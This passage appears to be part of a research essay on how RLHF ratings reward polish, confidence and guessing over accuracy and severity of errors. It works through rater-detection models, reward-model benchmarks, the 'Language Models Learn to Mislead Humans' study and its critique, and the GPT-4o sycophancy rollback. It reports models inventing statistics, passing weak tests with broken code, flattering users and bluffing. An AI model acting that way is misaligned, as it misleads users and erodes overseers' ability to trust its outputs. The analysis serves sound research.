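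$$P = d\,\sigma(b-w) + (1-d)\,\sigma(b)$$

A reward model that matches these choices gives the wrong answer a lead over the correct one of

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

A negative lead means the correct answer scores higher. The table uses $b = 0.5$, so the wrong answer would win 62 percent of the time on style alone.

| Raters who notice the error | Wrong answer wins, $w = 2$ | Its reward lead, $w = 2$ | Wrong answer wins, unlimited $w$ |
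|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18% | −1.50 | 0% |
| 50% | 40% | −0.40 | 31% |
| 20% | 53% | +0.14 | 50% |

If every rater notices the error, the correct answer scores 1.5 points higher. If only one in five notices it, the wrong answer scores higher, even though the raters who notice the error penalise it heavily. One in five is close to the rough estimate for crowd raters in *Style Over Substance*.

When raters only choose between answers, a harsher penalty for errors hardly helps if most raters miss them. With an unlimited penalty, the 20 percent of raters who notice the error never choose the wrong answer, but the other 80 percent still choose it 62 percent of the time, so its overall win rate is just under 50 percent. Doubling the penalty weight from 2 to 4 lowers the wrong answer's win rate from 53 to 50 percent, while doubling the share of raters who notice the error lowers it to 45 percent.

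With an unlimited penalty, the wrong answer loses whenever $d$ exceeds $(1-e^{-b})/2$. This threshold is 20 percent for $b = 0.5$ and 32 percent for $b = 1$. It never reaches 50 percent, so better style can't make up for an error that more than half of raters see and refuse to accept.

The model leaves out raters who see errors that aren't there. If 5 percent of raters wrongly subtract 2 points from the correct answer, the wrong answer's lead in the last row grows from 0.14 to 0.20. The model also treats style and detection as separate, although a confident tone may affect both. The highest detection rates compatible with Hosking and colleagues' data were 30 percent for neutral answers and 18 percent for assertive ones. At those rates, switching from a neutral to an assertive tone would raise the wrong answer's lead from −0.04 to +0.17, not counting any extra liking for the tone itself. *When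 Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) shows more generally that RLHF can favour behaviour that raters overestimate when they see only part of what happened.

### Which errors it pays to fix

Training can't remove every error at once, partly because it penalizes the model for drifting from the reference model. Suppose a language model can correct either ten wrong dates in ten different answers or one wrong dose in an eleventh. Each wrong date does one unit of harm, and the wrong dose does 1,000. Raters notice a wrong date 30 percent of the time and the wrong dose 10 percent of the time, and they deduct the same amount for either.

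| Improvement | Noticed errors removed, on average | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ten dates | 3 | 10 |
| Correct one dose | 0.1 | 1,000 |

Correcting the dates earns about 30 times as much reward and prevents a hundredth of the harm.

Even if raters weighted errors sensibly, correcting the ten dates could still add more points than correcting the dose. Suppose raters who notice a wrong date deduct only 0.1 points, and raters who notice the wrong dose never choose that answer. If style is equal, correcting each date adds about 0.03 points, or 0.30 for all ten. Correcting the dose adds at most $\ln\frac{1+d}{1-d}$, where $d$ is the share of raters who notice it. That is 0.20 when one rater in ten notices.

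The example assumes that improvements compete, though a model that learns to check its facts could get both dates and doses right. Some competition does occur. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, followed 100 test comparisons through a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on raters' choices without a separate reward model. The fit to the raters' choices improved overall but got worse for 27 percent of prompts.

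### Rewards implied by the planted errors

Multiplying an Elo gap by $\ln 10/400$, or about 0.0058, converts it into a reward gap. Converting the scores from *Style Over Substance* this way gives both the accuracy incentive for planted errors and the incentive to write more.

| Change to an answer | Reward, crowd | Reward, experts |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one minor error | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Remove several major errors | 0.38 | 1.55 |
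| Replace several major errors with minor ones | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| Double the length of a correct 50-word answer | 0.70 | 0.77 |

With crowd ratings, a language model would gain nearly twice as much by doubling the length of a correct answer as by removing several major errors from a long one. It would gain almost nothing by making the errors less serious. With expert ratings, it would gain twice as much by removing the major errors as by adding length. Some of the reward for length is deserved, because a longer correct answer can be more useful. The expert figures rest on few comparisons, and the crowd figure of 0.04 is too small to distinguish from zero.

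We can use these scores to roughly check the model. The crowd would choose a long answer with major errors over a short correct one 58 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent based on length alone. If everyone who noticed the errors rejected the long answer, about 13 percent of raters noticed them. The comparison between long answers, where neither has an advantage in length, implies 19 percent. For experts, the two estimates are 54 and 65 percent. In both groups, the difference between the estimates could easily be due to chance, so a single detection rate for each group fits the data reasonably well.

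### When a guess earns more than an admission

A language model that lacks an answer can guess or admit that it doesn't know. Let $\ell$ be the reward that a confident answer loses by being wrong, and $a$ the reward it would lose by being replaced with an admission of ignorance. A guess that is right with probability $q$ loses $(1-q)\,\ell$ on average, so guessing earns more when

$$q > 1 - \frac{a}{\ell}$$

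*Style Over Substance* did not include admissions of ignorance, but its short correct answers can stand in for cautious ones. For experts, $\ell$ is 1.55 and $a$ is 0.77, so a guess is rated higher on average than a cautious answer when it is more likely right than wrong. For the crowd, $\ell$ is 0.38 and $a$ is 0.70, which puts the threshold below zero, so even a guess with no chance of being right would outscore the cautious answer. Real admissions probably do worse than short correct answers, which would lower both thresholds. When Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues had people choose between a confident falsehood and an admission, the falsehood led by about 0.8.

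A larger experiment found the same order. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 Americans each rated 18 answers to general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Some answers were true, some were false, and most participants also saw a few refusals. The published averages imply a mean satisfaction of about 3.8 out of 5 for true answers and 3.0 for false ones. Refusals scored between 1.2 and 1.9, so a model trained on these ratings would always score higher on average by guessing than by refusing.

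Participants rated false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than true ones. Nahar and colleagues conclude that satisfaction depends on more than perceived accuracy. But the false answers still scored about 3.1 out of 5 for accuracy, so many participants can't have known they were false. The ranking therefore doesn't show that people prefer a known falsehood to a refusal. The questions also had established answers, which made a refusal look like a failure rather than proper caution.

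Giving a short reason for refusing, such as having found conflicting information, raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.2 to 1.9 when two of the 18 answers were refusals, but made no clear difference when four were. People's overall opinion of the chatbot did not depend reliably on whether it had refused zero, two or four times. The pressure to guess may therefore come mainly from rating answers one at a time, and developers might reduce it by using ratings of whole conversations.

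### The comparison with exams

Tests of AI models can create the same pressure without any human rater. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students who bluff in exams. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests reviewed in the paper gave no credit for expressing uncertainty.

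Their remedy is to subtract $L$ points for a wrong answer. A guess then earns $q - (1-q)L$ on average, which is positive only if

$$q > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer makes guessing worthwhile above 50 percent confidence, and a penalty of 9 makes it worthwhile above 90 percent. The equivalent penalty in ratings is $\ell/a - 1$. It is about 1 for the experts in *Style Over Substance* and −0.45 for the crowd, which is like an exam that gives 0.45 points for a wrong answer and none for a blank. An examiner with an answer key catches every wrong answer, so a wrong guess scores no better than a blank. Crowd raters have no key, so their ratings can reward bluffing more than an ordinary exam does.

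In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the argument with 4,326 factual questions and four leading models of late 2025. They had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28 to 9 percent and correct answers from 71 to 61 percent. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change, but with a one-point penalty for each error, the average score rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

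The right penalty for an error depends on its severity. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing a meaning for an acronym does less harm than giving the wrong capacity limit for a lift. But their formal analysis treats all errors alike, and they consider it impractical to match penalties to real harm. They propose instead including a penalty in each test question, so that a model can adjust its caution. People who ask a chatbot about a child's medicine rarely specify one. If raters deduct the same amount for every error and dislike every admission of uncertainty equally, training gives the model one confidence threshold for all subjects, and it will need no more confidence to guess a dose than to guess a date.

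Developers can also set the threshold themselves. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) did this with questions whose answers a program could check. Moderate rewards for "I don't know" substantially reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

### Whether choices can show severity

A single choice records only a win or a loss, but win rates can still reflect how severe errors are, as long as raters reject answers with dangerous errors more often than answers with harmless ones.

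Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only choices between answers can always find the model a developer would like best. Suppose model A gives the better answer to a medical question and model B the better answer to a question about style. One developer cares more about medicine and another about style, but they agree on which answer is better in each case. Because their choices are identical, any method that uses only those choices must select the same model for both developers, and it will be the wrong model for one of them.

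The proof assumes that the better answer wins every comparison. Real raters are inconsistent, and if they are more consistent when the difference matters more, win rates contain information that the proof leaves out. Whitfill and Slocum reply that nearly everyone would choose a text without an obvious spelling mistake over the same text with it, and sound medical advice over dangerously wrong advice. Both win rates are close to 100 percent, so the Bradley-Terry formula treats the two improvements as equally important. They add that most datasets compare any two answers only once, but this objection is weaker because a reward model can learn from many similar pairs.

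Win rates also cover too narrow a range. If a wrong year lowers an answer's score by 0.1 points, an error 1,000 times as harmful should lower it by 100, and raters would choose the harmful answer about once in $10^{43}$ comparisons. In practice, raters sometimes click the wrong button. If they do so in one choice in a hundred, the score gap inferred from win rates can't exceed $\ln 99$, or about 4.6. Win rates can therefore show that a wrong dose is worse than a wrong year, but not that it is 1,000 times worse.

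The alternative that Whitfill and Slocum propose is to ask raters how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. This changes the arithmetic of missed errors. If a reward model learns the average amount, the wrong answer's lead is

$$b - d\,w$$

A large weight can now make up for poor detection. With $b = 0.5$ and one rater in five noticing the error, the correct answer earns more when $w$ exceeds 2.5. In the example of the dates and the dose, weights in proportion to harm would make the dose worth 100 points and the ten dates 3. This works only if the scale is open-ended, because on a ten-point scale an error that one rater in ten notices can lower the average by at most 0.9 points.

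Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 such judgements, which took raters an estimated 6 to 10 percent longer than plain choices. In a small test, raters also said which of two models they preferred overall when the models differed on only three prompts. Training on the payments selected a preferred model in 90 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83 percent for training on choices. In full training runs, training on payments produced the preferred answer 52 percent of the time, and training on choices 51 percent. When the researchers gave more weight to comparisons that raters valued highly, the figures were 57 and 53 percent. Training on payments did worse on differences of style, as one would expect if it gives them lower priority.

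None of this shows that payments capture the severity of factual errors. In the researchers' example of a high payment, the rejected answer was only a spreadsheet error message, which is an obvious failure. The payments were also hypothetical, as they were in the bird survey, where the amounts barely changed with the number of birds. And a rater who doesn't notice the wrong dose would offer nothing to correct it.

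### Random mistakes and shared ones

One argument for ordinary ratings is that reward models tolerate a lot of noise. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), random noise changed 33.6 percent of 300,000 preference labels, and performance still followed roughly the same trend as with clean labels. The researchers suspect that more data is needed for the noise to average out. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested reward models that learn from graded preferences, using RewardBench, which measures how well reward models pick the better answer. With a quarter of the labels randomised, the reward model scored 0.804, close to its score without noise. With half randomised, it still scored 0.757, though accuracy fell more on reasoning and on difficult conversations.

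Missed errors are different because they can reverse the ranking. In the earlier case, where one rater in five notices the error and deducts 2 points, the wrong answer would win 44 percent of the time if the other four raters chose at random. The correct answer would keep a small lead, and more data would make that lead easier to detect. But raters who miss the error choose the better-written answer 62 percent of the time, which raises the wrong answer's win rate to 53 percent. Collecting more ratings then only makes the reward model more confident in the wrong ranking.

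*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same distinction for biases that come from raters' circumstances. It argues that a reward model will absorb a bias that pushes many raters in the same direction, and that a larger dataset does not reliably prevent this. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) adds that mistakes in preference data depend on the example, and that later training amplifies them. Adding raters can still help if the new ones have different blind spots. A pharmacist is likely to notice a wrong dose that a hundred crowd raters would miss, but the crowd raters would win a simple majority vote.

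### Blatant errors still lose

The model also explains why RLHF can make answers more accurate overall. When nearly everyone notices an error, the correct answer has a large lead in the ratings, and training removes the error. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF and related methods reduce conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The explanation fits conspiracy theories, which many raters recognise, better than common misconceptions, which raters may share.

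Removing obvious errors changes the mix of errors that remain. With the usual penalty for drift, fully optimised training multiplies the odds of a wrong answer against the correct one by $e^{g/\beta}$, where $g$ is the wrong answer's reward lead and $\beta$ is the penalty's strength. Suppose errors are rare, and half are blatant, noticed by 90 percent of raters, while the other half are subtle, noticed by 10 percent. With $b = 0.5$ and $w = 2$ as before, the blatant errors have a reward lead of −1.23 and the subtle ones +0.32.

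If $\beta$ is 1, blatant errors fall by 71 percent and subtle ones rise by 37 percent. Total errors drop by about 17 percent, but the chance that a rater notices a remaining error falls from 50 to 24 percent. If developers weaken the penalty to a quarter of that strength, blatant errors almost disappear, subtle ones more than triple, and the total rises by nearly 80 percent. Ratings that make a model more accurate under light training can thus make it less accurate under heavy training.

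## Reward models and trained models put to the test

Researchers can look for the predicted reward gap without recruiting raters by testing whether a trained reward model scores a plain correct answer above a polished wrong one. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) did this in *RM-Bench* with nearly 40 reward models, using general questions, mathematics, code and safety. For the general questions, they planted factual errors in GPT-4o's answers and had people verify the errors. For mathematics and code, they took one right and one wrong answer from GPT-4o's attempts. They then produced each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. This let them compare a correct answer with a wrong one in a plainer, identical or richer style.

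One example concerns Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about superposition in quantum physics. A reward model gave a correct one-sentence answer a score of 4.48. It gave the same sentence 4.47 when "superposition" was changed to "entanglement", which is a different phenomenon, and 4.66 when the wrong sentence also gained a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry scale, they correspond to a 50.2 percent chance that a rater would choose the correct answer over its faulty copy, and a 54 percent chance that a rater would choose the longer wrong answer over the correct one.

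### Correctness against style

The table shows how often three reward models preferred the correct answer. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Reward model | Correct answer has the richer style | Same style | Wrong answer has the richer style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 2024 | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 2025 | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, experimental version | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

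The 2024 model had the highest average of all the models Liu, Yao and colleagues tested. But when the wrong answer had the richer style, it chose the correct answer less than half the time, and only 28 percent of the time in mathematics and 31 percent in code. The 2025 results come from *Skywork-Reward-V2*, in which Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a model of the same size on 26 million carefully selected comparisons.

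Converting the percentages to log-odds shows roughly what improved. When both answers have the same style, the log-odds measure how well a reward model separates right from wrong. Half the difference between the log-odds in the two cases where the styles differ measures the influence of style. In 2024 both figures were about 1.1, so style counted about as much as correctness. In the 2025 model, the correctness figure rose to 2.9 while the style figure fell only to 0.8, so most of the improvement came from recognising errors better rather than from ignoring style.

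Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared three ways of having people label training data for a reward model that initially averaged 71.0 points across several tests. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the average by 0.4 points. Adding guidelines for each comparison raised it by 1.1 points. A full protocol, which required annotators to use a search engine for factual claims and to have code executed, raised it by 3.2 points. Better checking probably contributed to this gain, but annotators could also consult leading language models, so the gain isn't due to searching alone. Adding 12 million unselected comparisons produced no improvement over the starting model, as one would expect if many of the labels shared the same mistakes.

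*RM-Bench* took its prompts from public tests, so later reward models may have trained on similar material. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly used unpublished questions from real chatbot users. In its factuality test, a reward model must score the one accurate answer above three inaccurate ones, so guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. Some of the wrong answers contain natural errors, and others come from models told to make subtle ones. Skywork-Reward-V2, which scored highest on the benchmark overall, succeeded on 84.6 percent of the 475 factuality questions, and the best model on factuality alone reached 87.2 percent.

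Beating three wrong answers at once is harder than beating one. If the three comparisons were independent, a success rate of 84.6 percent would correspond to about 95 percent for a single pair. If the reward model tends to fail all three together, the single-pair rate could be as low as 85 percent. Both figures are far above the crowd raters' success rate with planted errors in *Style Over Substance*, although the questions and errors were different. Two language models labeled the answers for accuracy, and Malik and colleagues only spot-checked the results, so an answer with an error that both models missed could be labeled correct.

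### No test of severity

None of these tests varies how much harm an error would do. A reward model loses as many points for missing an error in a trivial date as for missing a lethal error in a dose. The 2024 Skywork model got 96 percent of the safety comparisons in *RM-Bench* right, but these test whether it prefers answers that refuse dangerous requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions, and help with harmless ones, such as a question about a video game. A reward model can learn to do this without learning to recognise dangerous mistakes in well-meant advice.

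Malik and colleagues include one test that measures the size of score gaps as well as their direction. It uses prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow." A good reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally, and both well above any wrong answer. The test checks whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones.

A severity test could work similarly. An experimenter could give a reward model the correct answer about the fever medicine and its two faulty copies, and compare how much each error lowers the score. This would need many sets of answers, because a single score can depend on incidental wording, but it would need no new ratings. It would also avoid the problem of human raters guessing the purpose of the comparison, since the reward model would score each copy separately.

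### Confident wording

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2025), Leng and colleagues attached confidence scores from 0 to 10 to answers. They found that reward models tended to favour high stated confidence whether or not the answer was right.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found the same tendency in five reward models, including Skywork-Reward-V2. They presented answers to questions of fact and reasoning either bluntly or after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A reward model may reasonably prefer a blunt correct answer to a hedged one, but it should score a hedged wrong answer above a blunt wrong one, because the hedge warns the reader. All five models preferred the blunt wrong answer. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models preferred it to a wrong one 22.6 percent less often on average.

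In a second test, Fein and colleagues attached the label "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each answer and recorded which label earned the most reward. A well-calibrated reward model would favour high confidence for answers to questions it can judge correctly and low confidence for the rest. The correlation between the favoured label and correctness was 0.35 for the best model and practically zero for the worst.

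Part of the problem is easy to remove. Fein and colleagues took the reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes before producing a score, and averaged them separately for hedged and blunt answers. The difference between the two averages gives a direction $\mathbf{p}$, scaled to length one, that represents hedging. They then subtracted that component from the activations $\mathbf{h}$ of every answer:

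$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

After this change, each reward model gave higher scores to blunt answers on questions where it had ranked the plain answers correctly, and to hedged answers where it had ranked them wrongly. The reward models had evidently contained some information about their own reliability, but a general bias against hedging had masked it. Their average score on *RewardBench 2* stayed at 70.1 percent. A similar correction for the confidence labels was less dependable. At full strength, it raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the best model.

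Agreement with the user was harder to correct. Fein and colleagues selected questions that a reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models favoured the suggested answer between 24 and 63 percent of the time. The 2025 Skywork model did so 31 percent of the time, even though it had been largely unaffected by length and formatting. Removing a single direction reduced agreement with wrong suggestions only with side effects, such as less agreement with correct ones.

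Several newer reward models penalised long answers, whereas rater experiments would predict a preference for them. These models sometimes scored a wrong solution of about 180 words above a correct one of nearly 480. Their developers had tried to remove the known preference for length and had overcorrected. Developers can correct a rater habit once they know about it, so a reward model doesn't simply copy its raters. The tests also don't show that human raters caused the bias against hedging, because language models labelled much of the data behind current reward models and may have introduced the same bias.

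The evidence that such rewards make the finished language model more assertive is weak. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, a Meta model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of perceived quality. Cohere had fine-tuned Command on preference scores, while Meta had repeatedly collected and scored new answers from Llama 2 during training. But the two models also differ in size, data and developer, and Hosking and colleagues call the result preliminary. Llama 2 also wasn't assertive in every answer. Asked how to make sloe gin without any style instruction, it warned that this might be illegal and that some recipes might be toxic. When told to be authoritative, it began a recipe in a cheerful tone. Its training may have made it better at adopting whatever tone the prompt called for.

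### Did training teach models to mislead?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made the best-known attempt to measure how RLHF affects human judgement, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long texts and another to write programs, and had people judge each model's output from before and after RLHF.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge the choice and could consult the text, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words. In the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

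Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the reading task. One imitated human judgements of similar arguments, and the other learned from general preferences on Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong answers.

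| Task and source of reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The often-quoted increases of 24.1 and 18.3 percent are in percentage points. Evaluators' overall approval rate rose by 6 to 14 points after RLHF, but the models had hardly become more accurate. Evaluators were no less careful after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after, and spent slightly longer on programs from the RLHF-trained model.

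The trained models' errors were harder to catch. In one answer to a reading question, the model invented economic statistics about free access to research, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed every test an evaluator tried. In one case, its program passed only 27 percent of the full set of tests, compared with 58 percent for the earlier model's program. But the earlier program was easier to read, and evaluators could quickly find its mistake. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded true correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

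### The bugs in the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, had planned to build on these experiments. While rerunning the reading task, they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time. They then found two serious problems in the original code.

During training, the reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the language model's argument, but not the text that the question was about. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right, but could not check whether it was. The language model received only the start of each text. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened texts, and it judged that 86 to 89 percent of the shortened ones left out information needed to answer the question. A model missing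 this information can rarely determine the correct answer, but it can still learn to argue persuasively for a guess.

The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code.

Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original training result for the general reward model. They then gave both models the full text, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and asked the model to reason before answering. They also revised the reward model's instructions and had quotations marked as verified or unverified. Accuracy had slipped during the original training, but with these changes it rose from 49 to 72 percent by one of their figures and from 36 to 70 percent by another.

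The missing text explains why the model couldn't learn the right answers, but it can't be the whole reason accuracy originally fell. Chandna and colleagues attribute the failure entirely to the missing text in their summary. Yet when they kept the new model and instructions and removed the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell during training. The original decline was small, at 1.8 points in the evaluation by people. They also count a run as reward hacking only if accuracy falls, so they wouldn't count a model that became more persuasive at constant accuracy.

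Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately studied flawed supervision. They argued that people with little time can't check long texts and that many companies lack the computing power to train on full ones. They had not instructed or explicitly rewarded the models to deceive anyone. But their paper claimed to study a standard RLHF pipeline and did not mention that the reward models had no access to the text, which their evaluators could consult. Readers who took the results as typical of ordinary training had good reason to feel misled.

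Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three training setups, the one with the general reward model. The 24.1-point increase came from the other reading setup and the 18.3-point increase from programming. They expect the other reading setup to have the same flaw, since its reward model also learned without seeing the text. They explored programming only briefly and did not repeat any of the human evaluations. The original evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the models after training, but this finding no longer supports an estimate of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

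The two sets of results fit the simple model of the accuracy incentive. A reward model that has no access to the evidence has almost no chance of detecting errors, so training on its scores improves little except presentation. Training makes answers more accurate when the reward model has the full text and marked quotations, which give it an unusually good chance of detecting errors. Most commercial raters work somewhere between these extremes, but neither experiment shows where they fall.

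### Approval from users

Chandna and colleagues consider it clearly true in theory that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. They distinguish such feedback from the judgements of paid annotators, who may have instructions, time and sources. Users click on an answer in passing and may reward it for agreeing with them.

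In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI said the following month that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI had released the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Its standard tests had looked good, and users in a trial had seemed to like the new version.

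The episode is strong evidence that user approval can make a model behave worse, but weaker evidence about factual errors. OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a measurement of the effect of the clicks alone. The main complaint was also that the model agreed too readily, not that it got more facts wrong.

Training a language model to sound warm can make it less accurate. In a 2026 study, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute fine-tuned several models to imitate warmer, more empathetic answers, then tested them on factual questions, including medical ones. The warmer models' error rates were about 7 percentage points higher on average, and the gap widened when users sounded sad. The training used no reward model or human preferences, so the study does not measure the effect of ratings.

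The Oxford result suggests that if raters reward warmth, they might cause new errors. The simple model of the accuracy incentive doesn't allow for this, because it treats style and correctness as separate features, so rewarding style can at worst leave existing errors in place. Rewarding clear headings need not add errors, since an answer can gain headings without changing what it tells the user.

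### How much training still depends on ratings

This matters less where developers can check answers automatically. Liu, Zeng and colleagues describe how many developers now reward a mathematics answer for matching the known solution and a program for passing its tests. A rater's preference for confident prose does not affect these rewards.

Published training reports describe a mixture of methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it trained its model R1 using automatic checks for mathematics, code and logic, but preference-based reward models for general requests. Moonshot, another Chinese company, reported the same year that its model Kimi K2 also learned from rubrics, which are written lists of what a good answer should do, and from a separate model that checked whether the source material supported each sentence. The leading American companies publish too little about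 their current methods for outsiders to calculate what share of training depends on human preferences.

Human judgement also reaches models less directly than it used to. Of the 26 million comparisons behind Skywork-Reward-V2, only about one million came from the stage that involved people, and language models labelled many of those by imitating people's verdicts on similar examples. Automatic methods sorted the rest of the 26 million. A small group of careful annotators can therefore improve a very large dataset, but an error they habitually overlook can spread just as widely. Malik and colleagues list uses of reward models outside RLHF, such as filtering training data and choosing the best of several answers after training. Even if a company relied on automatic checks for RLHF, human preferences could still influence its models through these other uses.

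The argument about raters is therefore weaker for mathematics and code than for advice and explanations, though automatic checks can also miss errors. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the reward came from two simple tests, and the model learned to pass them with broken programs.

Automatic checks don't necessarily reflect severity either. A program that fails one test usually gets no reward, whether the bug misplaces a comma or deletes a customer's records. But checking the final answer can sometimes work better than using a rater. In the example of the health service and the pill, a check of the final advice would accept the answer with the arithmetic slip and reject the one with the invalid inference, unlike a rater who checked only the figures. For a question about a child's fever, a rubric could penalize a wrong dose far more than a wrong year, if its writer had thought of the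 dose.

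## Trials of rating procedures that ask about severity

Whoever writes a rubric decides in advance how heavily to penalize each error. Raters can also judge the severity of each error as they read, if asked. Researchers who evaluate machine translation have asked raters to do this for years, so much of the evidence on whether people can do it reliably comes from their field.

### Marking errors in translations

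*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) used a version of the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) framework to rate translations. Professional translators highlighted every error, up to five per passage, and labelled each one by type and severity. An error is major if it may mislead the reader, usually because it changes the meaning significantly, and minor if it is noticeable but wouldn't mislead. Each major error adds 5 points to the passage's score and most minor errors add 1, so lower scores are better. Minor punctuation errors add only 0.1, and a passage too garbled to analyse gets the maximum of 25.

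Freitag and colleagues set the weights without any measurement of harm. They tried values from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it ranked translation systems stably while still separating them clearly. The MQM standard also has a "critical" level, with recommended weights of 1, 10 and 100 for minor, major and critical errors. Freitag and colleagues dropped that level because it depends on how people will use a text, and they expected annotators to disagree about it.

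Suppose one answer about the fever medicine gives the right dose but contains three harmless slips, such as the wrong year for the guideline. Another answer has only one error, the tenfold dose. The table shows both answers' scores under several scoring methods. The last two rows give the average scores if raters catch 30 percent of slips and 10 percent of wrong doses, the detection rates used earlier.

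| Scoring method (lower is better) | Three harmless slips | Tenfold dose |
|---|---|---|
| Number of errors | 3 | 1 |
| Minor errors 1 point, major errors 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Same weights, some errors missed | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Critical error 100 points, some errors missed | 0.9 | 10 |

The weighted score ranks the safe answer above the one that could poison the child, whereas a plain count of errors does the reverse. But a ratio of five to one is small for such a difference in harm. Six harmless slips would outweigh the wrong dose even if annotators noticed every error, and three are enough when they miss most wrong doses. A weight of 100 puts the safe answer first on average, although nine annotators in ten would still find nothing wrong with the dangerous one. Severity labels therefore mainly correct the problem of counting all errors equally. They improve detection only to the extent that annotators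 read more carefully when they have to mark every error.

### Experts and crowds rank systems differently

Freitag and colleagues applied the method to entries from a 2020 translation competition and to several human translations of the same texts. For English into German, the competition's raters, a mix of researchers and translators, ranked three human translations first, fourth and last out of ten. The professionals using MQM ranked the same three translations in the top three places. For Chinese into English, crowd workers ranked a human translation last out of nine, while the professionals ranked it second out of ten, behind another human translation.

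Severity labels explain little of this difference, and the raters' expertise seems to have mattered far more than the scoring formula. Other professional translators, who gave each passage only an overall score from 0 to 6, also put the human translations first and ranked the systems in nearly the same order. If major errors count the same as minor ones in the published scores, the human translations still lead in both languages, and only machine systems with similar scores change places.

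Severity labels could matter more for scoring single answers, which reward models learn from, than for ranking systems. Systems that make more major errors usually make more minor ones too, so weighting errors by severity rarely changes the ranking. But a single answer can easily have one serious error and no others. On individual passages, the correlation between the professionals' overall scores and their MQM scores was only about 0.5.

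MQM is expensive, at about one dollar per passage for three annotators by the MQM standard's estimate. Freitag and colleagues calculated that a reliable ranking takes about 950 ratings per system for English-to-German translation and 3,700 for Chinese-to-English. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) estimates that MQM can cost up to ten times as much per passage as a plain overall score, partly because it needs trained experts.

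### How well annotators agree

The main objection to severity labels is that annotators often disagree about where errors are and how serious they are. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) calculated agreement for two sets of English-to-German annotations by Freitag and colleagues. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.21 and 0.23 for whole passages, and 0.46 and 0.50 for the location of errors.

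Kocmi and colleagues had ten experienced annotators apply MQM to translations that another group had already marked. The earlier group had found 3.37 errors per passage, and the new group found 0.53. Some of the new annotators repeated their own work two months later.

| Comparison | Errors marked in overlapping places | Also given the same severity |
|---|---|---|
| Same annotators, two months apart | 29% | 17% |
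| Two groups of annotators | 50% | 24% |

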